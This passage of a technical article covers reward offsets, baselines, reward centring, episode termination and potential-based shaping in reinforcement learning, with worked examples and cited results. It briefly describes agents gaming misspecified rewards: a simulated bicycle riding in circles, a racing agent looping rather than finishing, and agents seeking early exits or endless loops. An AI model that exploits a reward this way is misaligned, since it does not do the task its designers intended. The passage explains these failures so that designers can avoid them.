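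Two papers from 2026 show that ordinary gradients also have problems. One of them, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, considers a bandit with two nearly equal good actions and many much worse ones. As the agent learns to avoid the bad actions, the scores of both good ones rise. Unless the step size is very small, the agent settles on one of the two more or less at random before it can tell which is better.

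*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that pushing bad actions down can also strengthen a mediocre one. Suppose a policy nearly always picks a mediocre action but occasionally picks a worse one. The update lowers the worse action's score and raises every other action's score in proportion to that action's current probability, so the mediocre action gets nearly all of the increase. Mei and Osband identify this as the reason ordinary softmax gradients can take exponentially long to leave a poor policy. Their remedy weights each update by a combination of the action's advantage and its improbability, so a rare success counts for much more than a rare failure.

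A more direct remedy is to choose actions from a broader distribution than the policy, for instance by acting at random 10% of the time, and to divide each natural-gradient update by the probability with which the action was actually chosen. This correction, called importance sampling, keeps the average update right even though the data are off-policy. Chung and colleagues proved that natural gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, as long as the probability of trying each action shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. The correction can increase the variance of the updates when the policy is close to uniform, but it reduces the variance when the policy almost always picks one action, which is when agents get stuck.

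*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) supports the view that random sampling causes the lock-in. It analyses softmax policies that train on their own actions, weighted by reward, in the limit of infinitely many samples per update. This limit removes chance from the updates, and the policy converges to the best action. Under some conditions, off-policy data speed up convergence.

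### Learning only from better-than-average actions

*ReLU to the Rescue* (Jesson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports good results from discarding every negative advantage, even though this leaves only updates that push upwards. Its method, VSOP, estimates the advantage of each action, replaces negative estimates with zero, and updates the policy with what remains.

The order of subtracting the baseline and discarding negative values matters. In the bandit with rewards of 10, 9 and 8, an agent without a baseline reinforces all three actions. If it first subtracts 9 and then discards negatives, it is left with 1, 0 and 0, so it reinforces only the best action. This resembles the reward-inaction automaton, except that success now means doing better than the policy's average. Clipping this way also changes the objective. For tasks with non-negative rewards, Jesson and colleagues proved that the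 clipped update maximizes a lower bound on the policy's value plus an extra term, rather than the value itself.

On MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot-control tasks, VSOP had higher median scores than PPO and three other standard algorithms. Removing the clipping was one of the two changes that lowered its performance most. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, VSOP did significantly better than PPO on eight, about the same on five and worse on three. But it did worse than PPO on MuJoCo when 2,048 copies of the environment ran in parallel with only ten steps each. VSOP also maintains some exploration by randomly switching off parts of the policy network while the agent acts, so the results do not show that clipping would be safe without this switching.

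### When failures score exactly zero

With no baseline, a return of zero produces no update. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied how this affects an agent that bids in auctions. Each episode has five auctions against a rival who always bids 5. The agent pays its own bid when it wins, so the most profitable bids are just above 5. If it loses all five auctions, it spends and earns nothing, so its return is zero.

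An agent that is learning to bid less can easily overshoot and drop below 5. Its data then consists mostly of losing episodes, from which REINFORCE without a baseline learns nothing. These episodes don't make losing more likely, as a committal update would, but they also don't move the agent back towards winning bids.

A positive baseline makes the zero reward for a losing bid negative, so losing bids become less likely as long as the agent wins often enough to keep the baseline up. A negative baseline would make losing bids more likely. In one setup, rewards repeatedly dropped from a high level without a baseline, and a learned baseline made these drops much rarer. The learned baseline did not prevent failures at a learning rate ten times higher. It also can't help an agent recover once it has almost stopped winning, because the data then contain almost no information about which bids would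 be profitable. Limiting the size of each update worked better for REINFORCE, and all runs with that limit kept earning high rewards, with or without a baseline. Kumar and colleagues tested only three random seeds per setting.

They also trained an actor-critic agent, which uses its value estimates both as a baseline and to predict future rewards. An error in the prediction can reverse the ranking of the actions, whereas an error in the baseline alone doesn't change it. Shortly before one collapse, bidding just above 5 was worth about 15 and bidding below 5 about 10. The agent's estimates implied values of about −5 and 0 respectively, so its updates favoured the losing bids below 5.

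## How an offset changes exploration and value estimates

Value-based agents have no baseline, but they can also get stuck on a poor action. A Q-learning agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimated value, and an untried action keeps its initial estimate. If all estimates start at 0 and every reward is positive, the first action the agent tries looks better than the rest, so the agent tends to repeat it. If every reward is negative, that first action looks worse than the untried ones, and the agent tries another.

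### Offsets and starting estimates

Each Q-learning update changes an estimate by α × δ, where δ is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose a designer adds c to every reward. Let k = c/(1 − γ), the amount by which the offset raises every true value, and write each estimate Q as P + k. The error becomes

δ = r + c + γ × [max P(s′, a′) + k] − [P(s, a) + k]

= r + γ × max P(s′, a′) − P(s, a) + [c − (1 − γ) × k].

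The last bracket is zero, so P follows the ordinary update for the original rewards. The offset survives only in the starting point: if Q starts at 0, P starts at −c/(1 − γ). Q and P differ by the same constant everywhere, so they always agree on which action is best. An agent with offset c and estimates starting at 0 therefore behaves, step for step, like an agent with the original rewards and estimates starting at −c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an offset of −1 has the same effect as starting every estimate at 100. (The cancellation needs a task that never ends, because at the end of an episode the next value is fixed at 0 and does not shift.)

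A choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 2 shows the effect. The step size is 0.5 and γ is 0, so each estimate predicts only the next reward. The agent always picks the action with the higher estimate and happens to try the worse action first. Each cell of the table gives the action chosen, followed by the new estimates for the worse and the better action.

| Draw | Original rewards, start at 0 | Offset of −5, start at 0 | Original rewards, start at 5 |
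|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worse: 0.5, 0 | worse: −2, 0 | worse: 3, 5 |
| 2 | worse: 0.75, 0 | better: −2, −1.5 | better: 3, 3.5 |
| 3 | worse: 0.875, 0 | better: −2, −2.25 | better: 3, 2.75 |
| 4 | worse: 0.94, 0 | worse: −3, −2.25 | worse: 2, 2.75 |
| 5 | worse: 0.97, 0 | better: −3, −2.63 | better: 2, 2.38 |

Without an offset, the agent never tries the better action. With an offset of −5, trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent switches back and forth until the estimates are low enough to separate the two actions. From the fifth draw on, it stays with the better one. The last two columns show the same sequence of actions, and their estimates always differ by 5. The agent still estimates the worse action's reward at 2, twice the true value, because it stops trying that action before the estimate is corrected.

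Occasional random actions would also keep the agent in the first column from getting stuck on the worse action. If it acted at random 10% of the time, it would try the better action about once in 20 steps. Exploring this way takes few steps when there are only two actions, but many more when a discovery requires a long sequence of the right ones.

### Searching for a goal

*Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) distinguishes two ways of scoring a task where the agent must reach a goal. The goal-reward representation gives a reward at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The action-penalty representation gives −1 for every action. It is almost the goal-reward representation with an offset of −1, since subtracting 1 from every reward turns a goal reward of 1 into 0 and all the zeros into −1. If actions have predictable results and γ is below 1, the shortest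 path is best under both.

They can differ greatly in how long the agent takes to find the goal. For example, an agent might start in the first cell of a 21-cell corridor with the goal in the last cell. In each cell, it can step forward or go back to the first cell. With a goal reward and estimates starting at 0, every estimate stays at 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, because every reward before then is 0. Until then, its actions depend only on how it breaks ties. If it chooses between the two actions with equal probability, it takes about 2.1 million steps on average to make the 20 forward steps in a row that it needs, and every extra cell doubles that figure. If it always breaks ties in favour of going back, it never reaches the goal.

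With an action penalty, the same agent reaches the goal within 650 steps, however it breaks ties. A short piece of bookkeeping shows why. Set the step size and γ to 1, and let U(s) be the highest estimate in state s. Taking an action then lowers its estimate by 1 + U(s) − U(s′). Along the agent's path, the U terms cancel, because the state in which one step ends is the state in which the next begins. So the estimates together fall by about 1 per step. But no estimate can fall below its true value, which is minus the number of steps to the goal by that route. In the corridor the true values add up to −630, so the agent runs out of room for further wandering after about that many steps. (Actions that leave it standing in the first cell account for the other 20.)

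The same reasoning limits the search in any task with n states where no two actions in a state lead to the same place. Such a task has at most n² estimates, and none can fall below −n, so the search takes at most on the order of n³ steps. Earlier researchers had concluded that an uninformed agent needs at least exponentially many steps in such tasks, or a more elaborate learning method to avoid this. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that changing either the rewards or the starting estimates is enough to avoid it.

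Raising the starting estimates also encourages exploration with a goal reward, provided γ is below 1. If γ = 0.9 and every estimate starts at 1, an unrewarded move's estimate falls to 0.9, so the agent prefers moves it hasn't tried. With γ = 1, the estimate would stay at 1 and the agent would again have to break ties between moves.

Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* gives the conditions for the n³ bound. There are finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and an action taken in a given state always has the same result. The agent can tell which state it is in and which actions are available, and the environment doesn't change. The agent uses a step size of 1 and always takes an action with the highest estimate. The proof doesn't cover noisy outcomes, which most practical tasks have.

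The order of the bound cannot be improved. Koenig and Simmons describe a row of states from which the agent can move one state forward or jump back to any earlier one. If the agent happens to try all the backward jumps first, it needs at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 states. The same minimum applies to any method that learns what an action does only by trying it, even if the method builds a map as it explores.

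A map does help in other tasks. Koenig and Simmons compared Q-learning with a variant that explores actions in the same order but uses a map to take the shortest known route to the next unexplored one. The variant never needs more steps than Q-learning. In one family of tasks with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while the variant needs at most 3,974. Penalising actions makes an agent leave familiar states, but doesn't help it plan an efficient route to new ones.

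### Optimism for exploring, caution for fixed data

The argument about starting values also applies to neural networks, even though they do not store a separate estimate for every action. Adding c to every reward is equivalent to subtracting c/(1 − γ) from all of the network's initial outputs. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, used this equivalence to choose negative offsets to make an agent explore and positive offsets to make it cautious.

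In their first example, an agent starts in one corner of a maze and receives +1 only on reaching the opposite corner. A negative offset made Q-learning succeed much sooner, and it worked better than the standard remedy, a bonus for rarely tried actions. The agent has to try an action before it can collect the bonus, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never try it. A negative offset makes the starting estimates optimistic, so untried actions are attractive from the start.

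The same problem affects random network distillation (RND), a popular curiosity method. RND trains one network to imitate a second, randomly initialised one, and gives the agent a bonus equal to the remaining error. The error is large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks with experience. At the start of training everything is unfamiliar, so RND adds about 1 to every reward. For a value-based learner, this is a positive offset, which discourages exploration.

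Sun and colleagues tested this with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, on five exploration tasks. Adding the usual RND bonus made DQN worse in all of them. Subtracting 1 from the bonus, so that it ran from −1 in familiar situations to 0 in new ones, made DQN with the bonus better than plain DQN, and subtracting 1.5 made it better still. An offset of −0.5 without the bonus also beat plain DQN. These tasks end when the agent reaches the goal, so some of the gain may come from negative rewards penalizing delay. The experiments do not separate this from the offset's effect on exploration.

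Caution is useful in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try actions itself. Many actions are missing from the data. If the network overestimates the value of one of them, the maximum in the Q-learning update selects that action and spreads the error to earlier states. An agent that could act would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. A positive offset raises the true values while leaving the estimates for unseen actions near their low starting point, so the agent stays with actions it has evidence for.

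Sun and colleagues added reward offsets to two offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL. BCQ keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, and CQL lowers the value estimates of actions missing from the data. Positive offsets improved both algorithms in all their experiments, and negative ones made them worse. Without an offset, BCQ's performance deteriorated during training as the policy overfitted the data, and a positive offset reduced the decline.

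For agents that can explore, they combined negative and positive offsets. Their method trains three networks on the same experience, one with 0.5 subtracted from the rewards, one with the rewards unchanged, and one with 0.5 added, and picks one of the three at random for each policy update. On all five simulated robot-control tasks, it beat TD3, the algorithm it builds on. On most of the tasks it also beat a version with three networks and no offsets, so the gain did not come merely from having more networks.

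Sun and colleagues admit that they have no theory for choosing the size of the offset. The tabular argument also doesn't fully apply to networks. In a table, a disappointing result lowers the estimate only for the action that was tried, but a network shares parameters between actions, so the same update can also lower the estimates for untried actions and remove the optimism about them before the agent tries them.

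### Small differences on top of a large constant

If optimism helps exploration, a designer might be tempted to subtract 1,000 from every reward. The trouble is that the estimates then have to travel a very long way before they are of any use. Naik and colleagues start from a decomposition that David Blackwell derived in 1962, which splits the value of a state in a continuing task into three parts:

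value of a state = r̄/(1 − γ) + relative value of the state + error

Here r̄ is the policy's average reward per step, and the error vanishes as γ approaches 1. Only the relative value differs noticeably between states. The first term is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect the choice of action, but it can be much larger than the other terms.

The paper's example is a loop of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and 0 for the other two moves. The average reward, r̄, is 1. The table lists each state's ordinary value and its value after subtracting r̄/(1 − γ).

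| Discount factor | Ordinary values of A, B, C | Values without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

The values of A and B always differ by about 2, which is 2% of their size when γ = 0.99. Adding 100 to every reward would raise all three values by another 10,000, and an error of 0.02% could then hide which of A and B is better.

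Learning the constant also takes time. Suppose every estimate in a table is too low by the same amount. The discounted next value is also too low, which hides most of the error, so each update removes only a fraction α × (1 − γ) of it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that fraction is a thousandth, and reducing an error of 10,000 to 1 takes about 9,200 updates of every entry. Until then, an estimate depends more on how often the agent has updated it than on how good the action is. The most familiar actions look best if the offset is large and positive, and worst if it is large and negative. In the negative case, the agent keeps exploring long after it has seen everything.

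Naik and colleagues argue that removing a constant offset from the rewards helps more than leaving a neural network to handle it through its bias, a parameter that raises or lowers the whole output at once. The network has to learn the bias together with every other weight, and the level at which the bias settles depends on all the network's other inputs.

### Subtracting the average reward

Reward centring replaces each reward r with r − R̄, where R̄ is an estimate of the average reward. The algorithm stores the common reward level in this one number and uses its value estimates for differences from that level. If the designer adds c to every reward, R̄ rises by c and the centred values do not change.

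When the agent learns about the policy it is following, a running average is sufficient:

R̄ ← R̄ + β × (r − R̄)

where β is a small step size. Off-policy learning is harder, because the rewards come from one policy and the agent wants to evaluate another. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with seven states in a row. Stepping off the right end earns 7, stepping off the left end earns 1, and both return the agent to the middle. A policy that goes left and right equally often earns 0.25 per step on average. If the data come from a policy that goes right 70% of the time, the running average settles near 0.5. An error of that size in R̄ leaves a constant of 0.25/(1 − γ) in the values, which is 25 when γ = 0.99. Importance sampling does not solve the problem by itself, since it corrects for how often each action occurs but not for how often the agent visits each state.

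Their off-policy version updates R̄ with the temporal-difference error instead. For Q-learning, the steps are

δ = r − R̄ + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × δ

R̄ ← R̄ + η × α × δ

where η sets how fast R̄ moves compared with the values. If all the estimates are too low by a common amount, δ is positive on average. Plain Q-learning would have to raise every estimate separately. Here R̄ rises as well, which lowers the level the estimates need to reach. In the seven-state task, this brought R̄ much closer to 0.25.

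The method doesn't remove the constant completely. In the special case where the best policy visits all N combinations of state and action equally often, R̄ settles at a fraction ηN/(1 − γ + ηN) of the true average. With 100 combinations, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that fraction is 99.9%. An imperfect estimate is tolerable, because an algorithm without centring is equivalent to one that keeps R̄ at 0, and it still converges when values are stored in a table.

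In the queue-management task described earlier, Naik and colleagues found that with γ = 0.99, Q-learning's values had a magnitude of about 268 without centring and 0.4 with it. With γ = 0.999, the uncentred values should have been roughly ten times larger, but they reached only 1,434 by the end of training, so the agent was apparently still learning the constant. Centring prevented the drop in performance that otherwise occurred at such high discount factors. In Catch, a game in which the agent moves a crate to catch falling fruit, plain Q-learning handled high discount factors with the original rewards, but not when the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward. The centred version performed well in both cases.

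Centring cancels the deliberate offsets of Sun and colleagues. Once R̄ includes a negative offset, subtracting R̄ removes the extra optimism the offset created, and an untried action with an estimate of 0 looks about average instead of excellent. A designer who centres the rewards therefore has to encourage exploration in some other way. Centring is also meant only for tasks that never end, because subtracting a constant from the rewards can change which policy is best in tasks that do end.

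### Shifting rewards by 100

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested offsets on a larger scale. They adapted 15 simulated robot tasks so that the rewards never stop, which means an offset cannot change the best policy. In some of these tasks, a robot that falls over receives a penalty of 10, returns to its starting position and carries on. They added 100 to every reward or subtracted 100 from it, and trained four standard algorithms, PPO and the off-policy methods DDPG, TD3 and SAC, for three million steps, with ten runs each.

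The table shows the results for HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot learns to run. Each figure is the change in final performance caused by the offset, which Wan and colleagues removed from the scores before comparing them. A change of −100% would mean the trained agent did no better than one acting at random.

| Algorithm | −100 | +100 | −100 with centring | +100 with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
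| DDPG | −46% | −93% | 0% | +2% |
| TD3 | −40% | −96% | 0% | +4% |
| SAC | −48% | −55% | +3% | 0% |
| PPO | −41% | −70% | +3% | +4% |

On Humanoid, a harder walking task, adding 100 to every reward left all three off-policy algorithms worse than random. With centring, none of the four algorithms lost more than 8%. DDPG and TD3 lost more from the positive offset than from the negative one in all five tasks of this kind, as one would expect if pessimistic estimates stopped them from exploring. PPO's performance also fell, although it uses a baseline. Its baseline comes from a value network and is wrong by the whole constant until the network has learned that constant.

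Centring also helped even with unshifted rewards. SAC improved by 158% on average across the 15 tasks, but almost all of that came from one swimming task in which the uncentred version had learned very little. Without that task, the average improvement was about 7%. High discount factors still hurt performance in some of these larger tasks even with centring, whereas Naik and colleagues saw no such decline in their smaller ones. The simple running average helped the off-policy algorithms more than the theory suggests it should, although the version based on temporal-difference errors did better overall.

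### When value errors crowd out the policy

An offset can also impair learning because of a software detail. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained PPO agents to protect a simulated network of ten computers from an attacker. In one scheme, the agent received 1 − c at each step when no computer was compromised and −c otherwise, with c ranging from −0.5 to 1.5. Every episode lasted exactly 100 steps, so all policies collected the same total offset, but c still greatly affected how well the agents learned.

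Bates and colleagues traced this to gradient clipping. PPO implementations usually limit the size of each update to prevent erratic jumps, scaling down any that exceed the limit. The widely used implementation they chose applies a single limit to the policy and value updates combined. With c = 1.5 and γ = 0.92, the value of a fully compromised network is about −1.5/0.08, or −18.75, while the value network's estimates start near 0. The large errors produce a large value gradient, so scaling down the combined update also shrinks the policy's part.

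They measured how much longer the value gradient was than the policy gradient at different settings of c.

| c | Value of a fully compromised network | Value gradient relative to policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.25 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | −6.25 | 5.7 |
| 1.0 | −12.50 | 9.7 |
| 1.5 | −18.75 | 14.4 |

Suppose the clipping limit is 0.5 and the policy gradient has a length of 1. Clipping leaves about 0.11 of it when c = 0, but only 0.035 when c = 1.5. The policy's part of the update is less than a third as large, for a reason unrelated to which actions are good.

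Bates and colleagues then gave the policy and the value estimates separate networks and separate clipping limits, and tuned some other settings. In the simpler version of the task, where the attacker and defender moved in a fixed order, all 25 runs now found the best policy at nearly every value of c. When the agent could also place decoys and the order of moves varied, c = 1.5 still gave the worst result, an average of 5.0 compromised computers, compared with 2.0 to 2.7 at the other values of c. Because they changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the clipping.

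They also tried an offset on a more detailed reward, which gave the agent −1 for each compromised computer. Adding 10 made it +1 for each safe computer. When the attacker moved first, an average of 1.57 computers were compromised with the all-negative reward and 1.49 with the all-positive one. Rewarding the agent only when the whole network was safe lowered the average to 0.90, so here the choice of events to reward mattered far more than the sign.

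## Why an offset changes the task when episodes can end

The network-defence episodes all had the same length, but in many tasks episode length depends on the agent's behaviour. A robot that falls over ends its episode early, and an agent that moves slowly through a maze prolongs its episode. An offset then changes the total reward by different amounts for different policies, so it can change which policy is best, even for an agent that learns perfectly.

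If an episode lasts T steps and there is no discounting, the return with an offset of c is

(R₁ + c) + (R₂ + c) + … + (R_T + c) = G + c × T.

On average, the offset adds c × E[T] to a policy's return, where E[T] is the policy's expected episode length. A positive offset therefore rewards longer episodes, and a negative one penalizes them.

Suppose three policies approach the same task at different speeds. The table gives their average returns with and without an offset.

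| Policy | Average length | Offset of −0.5 | No offset | Offset of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 10 steps | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Careful | 30 steps | −7 | 8 | 23 |
| Dawdling | 100 steps | −47 | 3 | 53 |

A different policy earns the most reward in each column. Without an offset, the careful policy earns 2 more than the hasty one but takes 20 steps longer, so the hasty policy earns more once the offset falls below −2/20, or −0.1. The dawdling policy earns 5 less than the careful one without an offset but takes 70 steps longer, so it earns more once the offset exceeds 5/70, or about 0.07.

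With discounting, the return becomes

G + c × (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

If γ = 0.99, an offset of c per step adds 9.6c to the discounted return of a 10-step episode, 63c to that of a 100-step episode and 100c to that of an episode that never ends. Discounting limits what an agent can gain by stalling, but the amount the offset adds still depends on the episode's length.

Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If the designer adds c to every reward before the end, those zeros don't change, so ending the episode becomes better or worse relative to everything else the agent could do.

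### Endless loops and early exits

Suppose an agent is next to a goal that gives a reward of G and ends the episode, but it could instead follow a loop that gives a reward of c per step. Looping forever is worth c/(1 − γ), so it is better than taking the goal when c/(1 − γ) exceeds G. With γ = 0.99 and G = 10, this happens when c exceeds 0.1. Waiting one step before taking the goal is worth c + γG, which exceeds G at the same threshold, so the agent either takes the goal at once or never takes it. If the steps towards the goal also give c, the threshold doesn't depend on the distance to the goal. Without discounting, looping forever is better for any positive c, however large G is.

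Loops like this can also arise without a constant offset. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away, so it learned to ride in circles, earning a reward on half of each one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a racing-game agent that also went round in circles instead of finishing the race. A loop whose rewards add up to more than zero is called a positive circuit, and a person who praises every step forward can create one by accident. A positive offset turns every loop that earned nothing into a positive circuit.

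Negative offsets can cause the opposite problem by making the agent end the episode early. Suppose a task has no discounting, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and taking a fatal exit next to the agent gives −5 in total. Walking n steps to the goal earns 10 − n, so the agent prefers the exit when the goal is more than 15 steps away. With a step penalty of 0.1, that limit would be 150 steps. The exit can be anything that stops the penalties, including the agent's own shutdown.

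Koenig and Liu studied failures after which the penalties continue, such as a robot getting stuck on a staircase indoors or a steep slope outdoors and never reaching its goal. They showed that when every action is penalized and there is no discounting, the best plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. A trapped robot is penalized forever, so even a small chance of getting trapped makes the expected total penalty infinite.

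Discounting removes the guarantee. Suppose γ = 0.9, a safe route takes 20 steps, and a shortcut takes 10 but has a 50% chance of trapping the robot. With a penalty of 1 per action, the safe route is worth −8.8 and the shortcut −8.3. With a reward of 1 at the goal and no penalties, the safe route is worth 0.14 and the shortcut 0.19, so the shortcut has the higher value in both cases. Koenig and Liu explain this by showing that discounting is equivalent to risk-seeking, and they give a procedure that eliminates the problem.

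Their guarantee also depends on what the simulator does after a fall. If the designer ends the episode when the robot falls down the stairs, the robot can avoid further penalties by falling.

### Shaping rewards that cancel

Adding extra rewards to guide an agent is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that do not cancel out, and gave a form that does. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), called the potential, for every state s, and adds

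F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If a cyclist's potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, riding 10 metres closer earns 10 and riding 10 metres back costs 10. A full circle earns nothing.

The sum over an episode shows why this works. Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Everything in between cancels, which leaves

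shaped return = G + γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

The agent cannot influence the potential of the first state. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term for the latest state shrinks to zero over time, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that does not have this form can make a worse policy look best.

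Potentials still affect learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as raising the agent's starting estimates by Φ(s). The equivalence derived earlier between offsets and optimistic or pessimistic starting estimates is the case where Φ is the same in every state.

In a task that ends, the term γ^T × Φ(final state) doesn't vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Finishing in the first earns 0 and in the second 100, but the designer has given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the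 first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, which returns the shaped rewards in the example to 0 and 100. He had earlier suggested cancelling the shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can also have misleading potentials. Setting the potential to zero also works for episodes that stop at a time limit. If an episode runs out of time in a state, that state's potential must be zero for that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

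A constant offset can be written in the same form. If Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, then F = γΦ − Φ = c at every step. The shaping formula then gives the same discounted return as above, so the offset changes the task only because the potential is not zero at the end of the episode. Setting the potential to zero there changes the amount added to the last reward from c to c/(1 − γ), which is the discounted total of the offsets the agent would have received from that step on if the episode had continued forever.

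In the earlier example with the loop and the goal worth 10, setting γ = 0.99 and c = 0.2 makes the loop worth 20, more than the goal. Adding a final reward of 0.2/0.01 = 20 when the episode ends raises the goal's value to 30, so it is again worth 10 more than the loop. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Sun and colleagues' work on offsets omits this final reward, so the constant shifts in that work can change the best policy in tasks that end.

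The closing reward restores the original task but can make learning harder. Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learning agents on a grid where every step gave a reward of −1 and episodes stopped after 250 steps. They added a potential that guided the agent towards the goal, plus a shift of +1 per step to cancel the −1. With γ = 0.95, the shift alone adds a closing reward of 20. Some runs found the goal very quickly, but others kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time, because the closing reward had made that cell look valuable. In a pole-balancing task, the agent dropped the pole almost immediately with every positive shift they tried. This is probably because the closing reward arrives all at once, while the agent has to learn the value of the equivalent stream of small rewards.

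According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on shaping rewards that are simpler than potential-based ones but can change the best policy.

### A hidden offset in imitation learning

Sometimes the offset comes from a formula, without anyone choosing it. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates for each step the probability D that it came from the expert. The reward rises with D, so the agent learns to produce steps that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

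Researchers have used three formulas for turning D into a reward.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give higher rewards to steps that look more like the expert's. But −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive, and the first exceeds the second by at least 1.39 at every step. Since the reward after an episode ends is 0 by default, switching between them can determine whether the agent tries to prolong its episodes or cut them short.

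Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the problem with a chain of three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent takes a detour, going from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both paths, so the best possible discriminator gives it a D of 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's path and a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. The backward move never appears in the demonstrations, so its D is 0. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The expert's path would earn more only if the reward for the move from 1 to 2 were below about 2% of the reward for the final move, and here it is 63%.

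An always-positive reward can also make an imitation method look better than it is. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to keep hopping, and a fall ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did and learned nothing from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

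Their repair is to give the state after the end a reward of its own. They add an explicit final state to both the demonstrations and the agent's episodes, marked by an extra input, and let the discriminator score it like any other. If the expert ends its episodes by reaching a goal, the final state appears in the demonstrations, and the agent can earn a reward for getting there. With a learned reward of r_end, the last step of an episode is worth

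r_T + γ × r_end/(1 − γ),

which has the same form as the closing payment for an offset, except that the data determine its size. (Calculating this sum directly made training much less stable than letting the agent learn the value of the final state.)

One test of the repair used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset recorded 600 demonstrations. The agent failed completely with the positive formula and no reward for the final state, but learned quickly with the repair.

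Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two faults survival bias and termination bias. Their analysis assumes a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, an agent can take the expert's action, earn R and finish, or it can alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever, which earns γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²). Looping earns more than finishing once γ exceeds 0.618, and in practice γ is nearly always higher. If wrong actions earn −R instead of 0, the loop earns −R/(1 + γ), and finishing is always better.

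Jena and colleagues therefore recommend the neutral formula, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. They compared it with the alternatives on five grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three can also end in failure, when the agent opens the wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order or touches lava. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded in 20 test episodes for each of three training runs.

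| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

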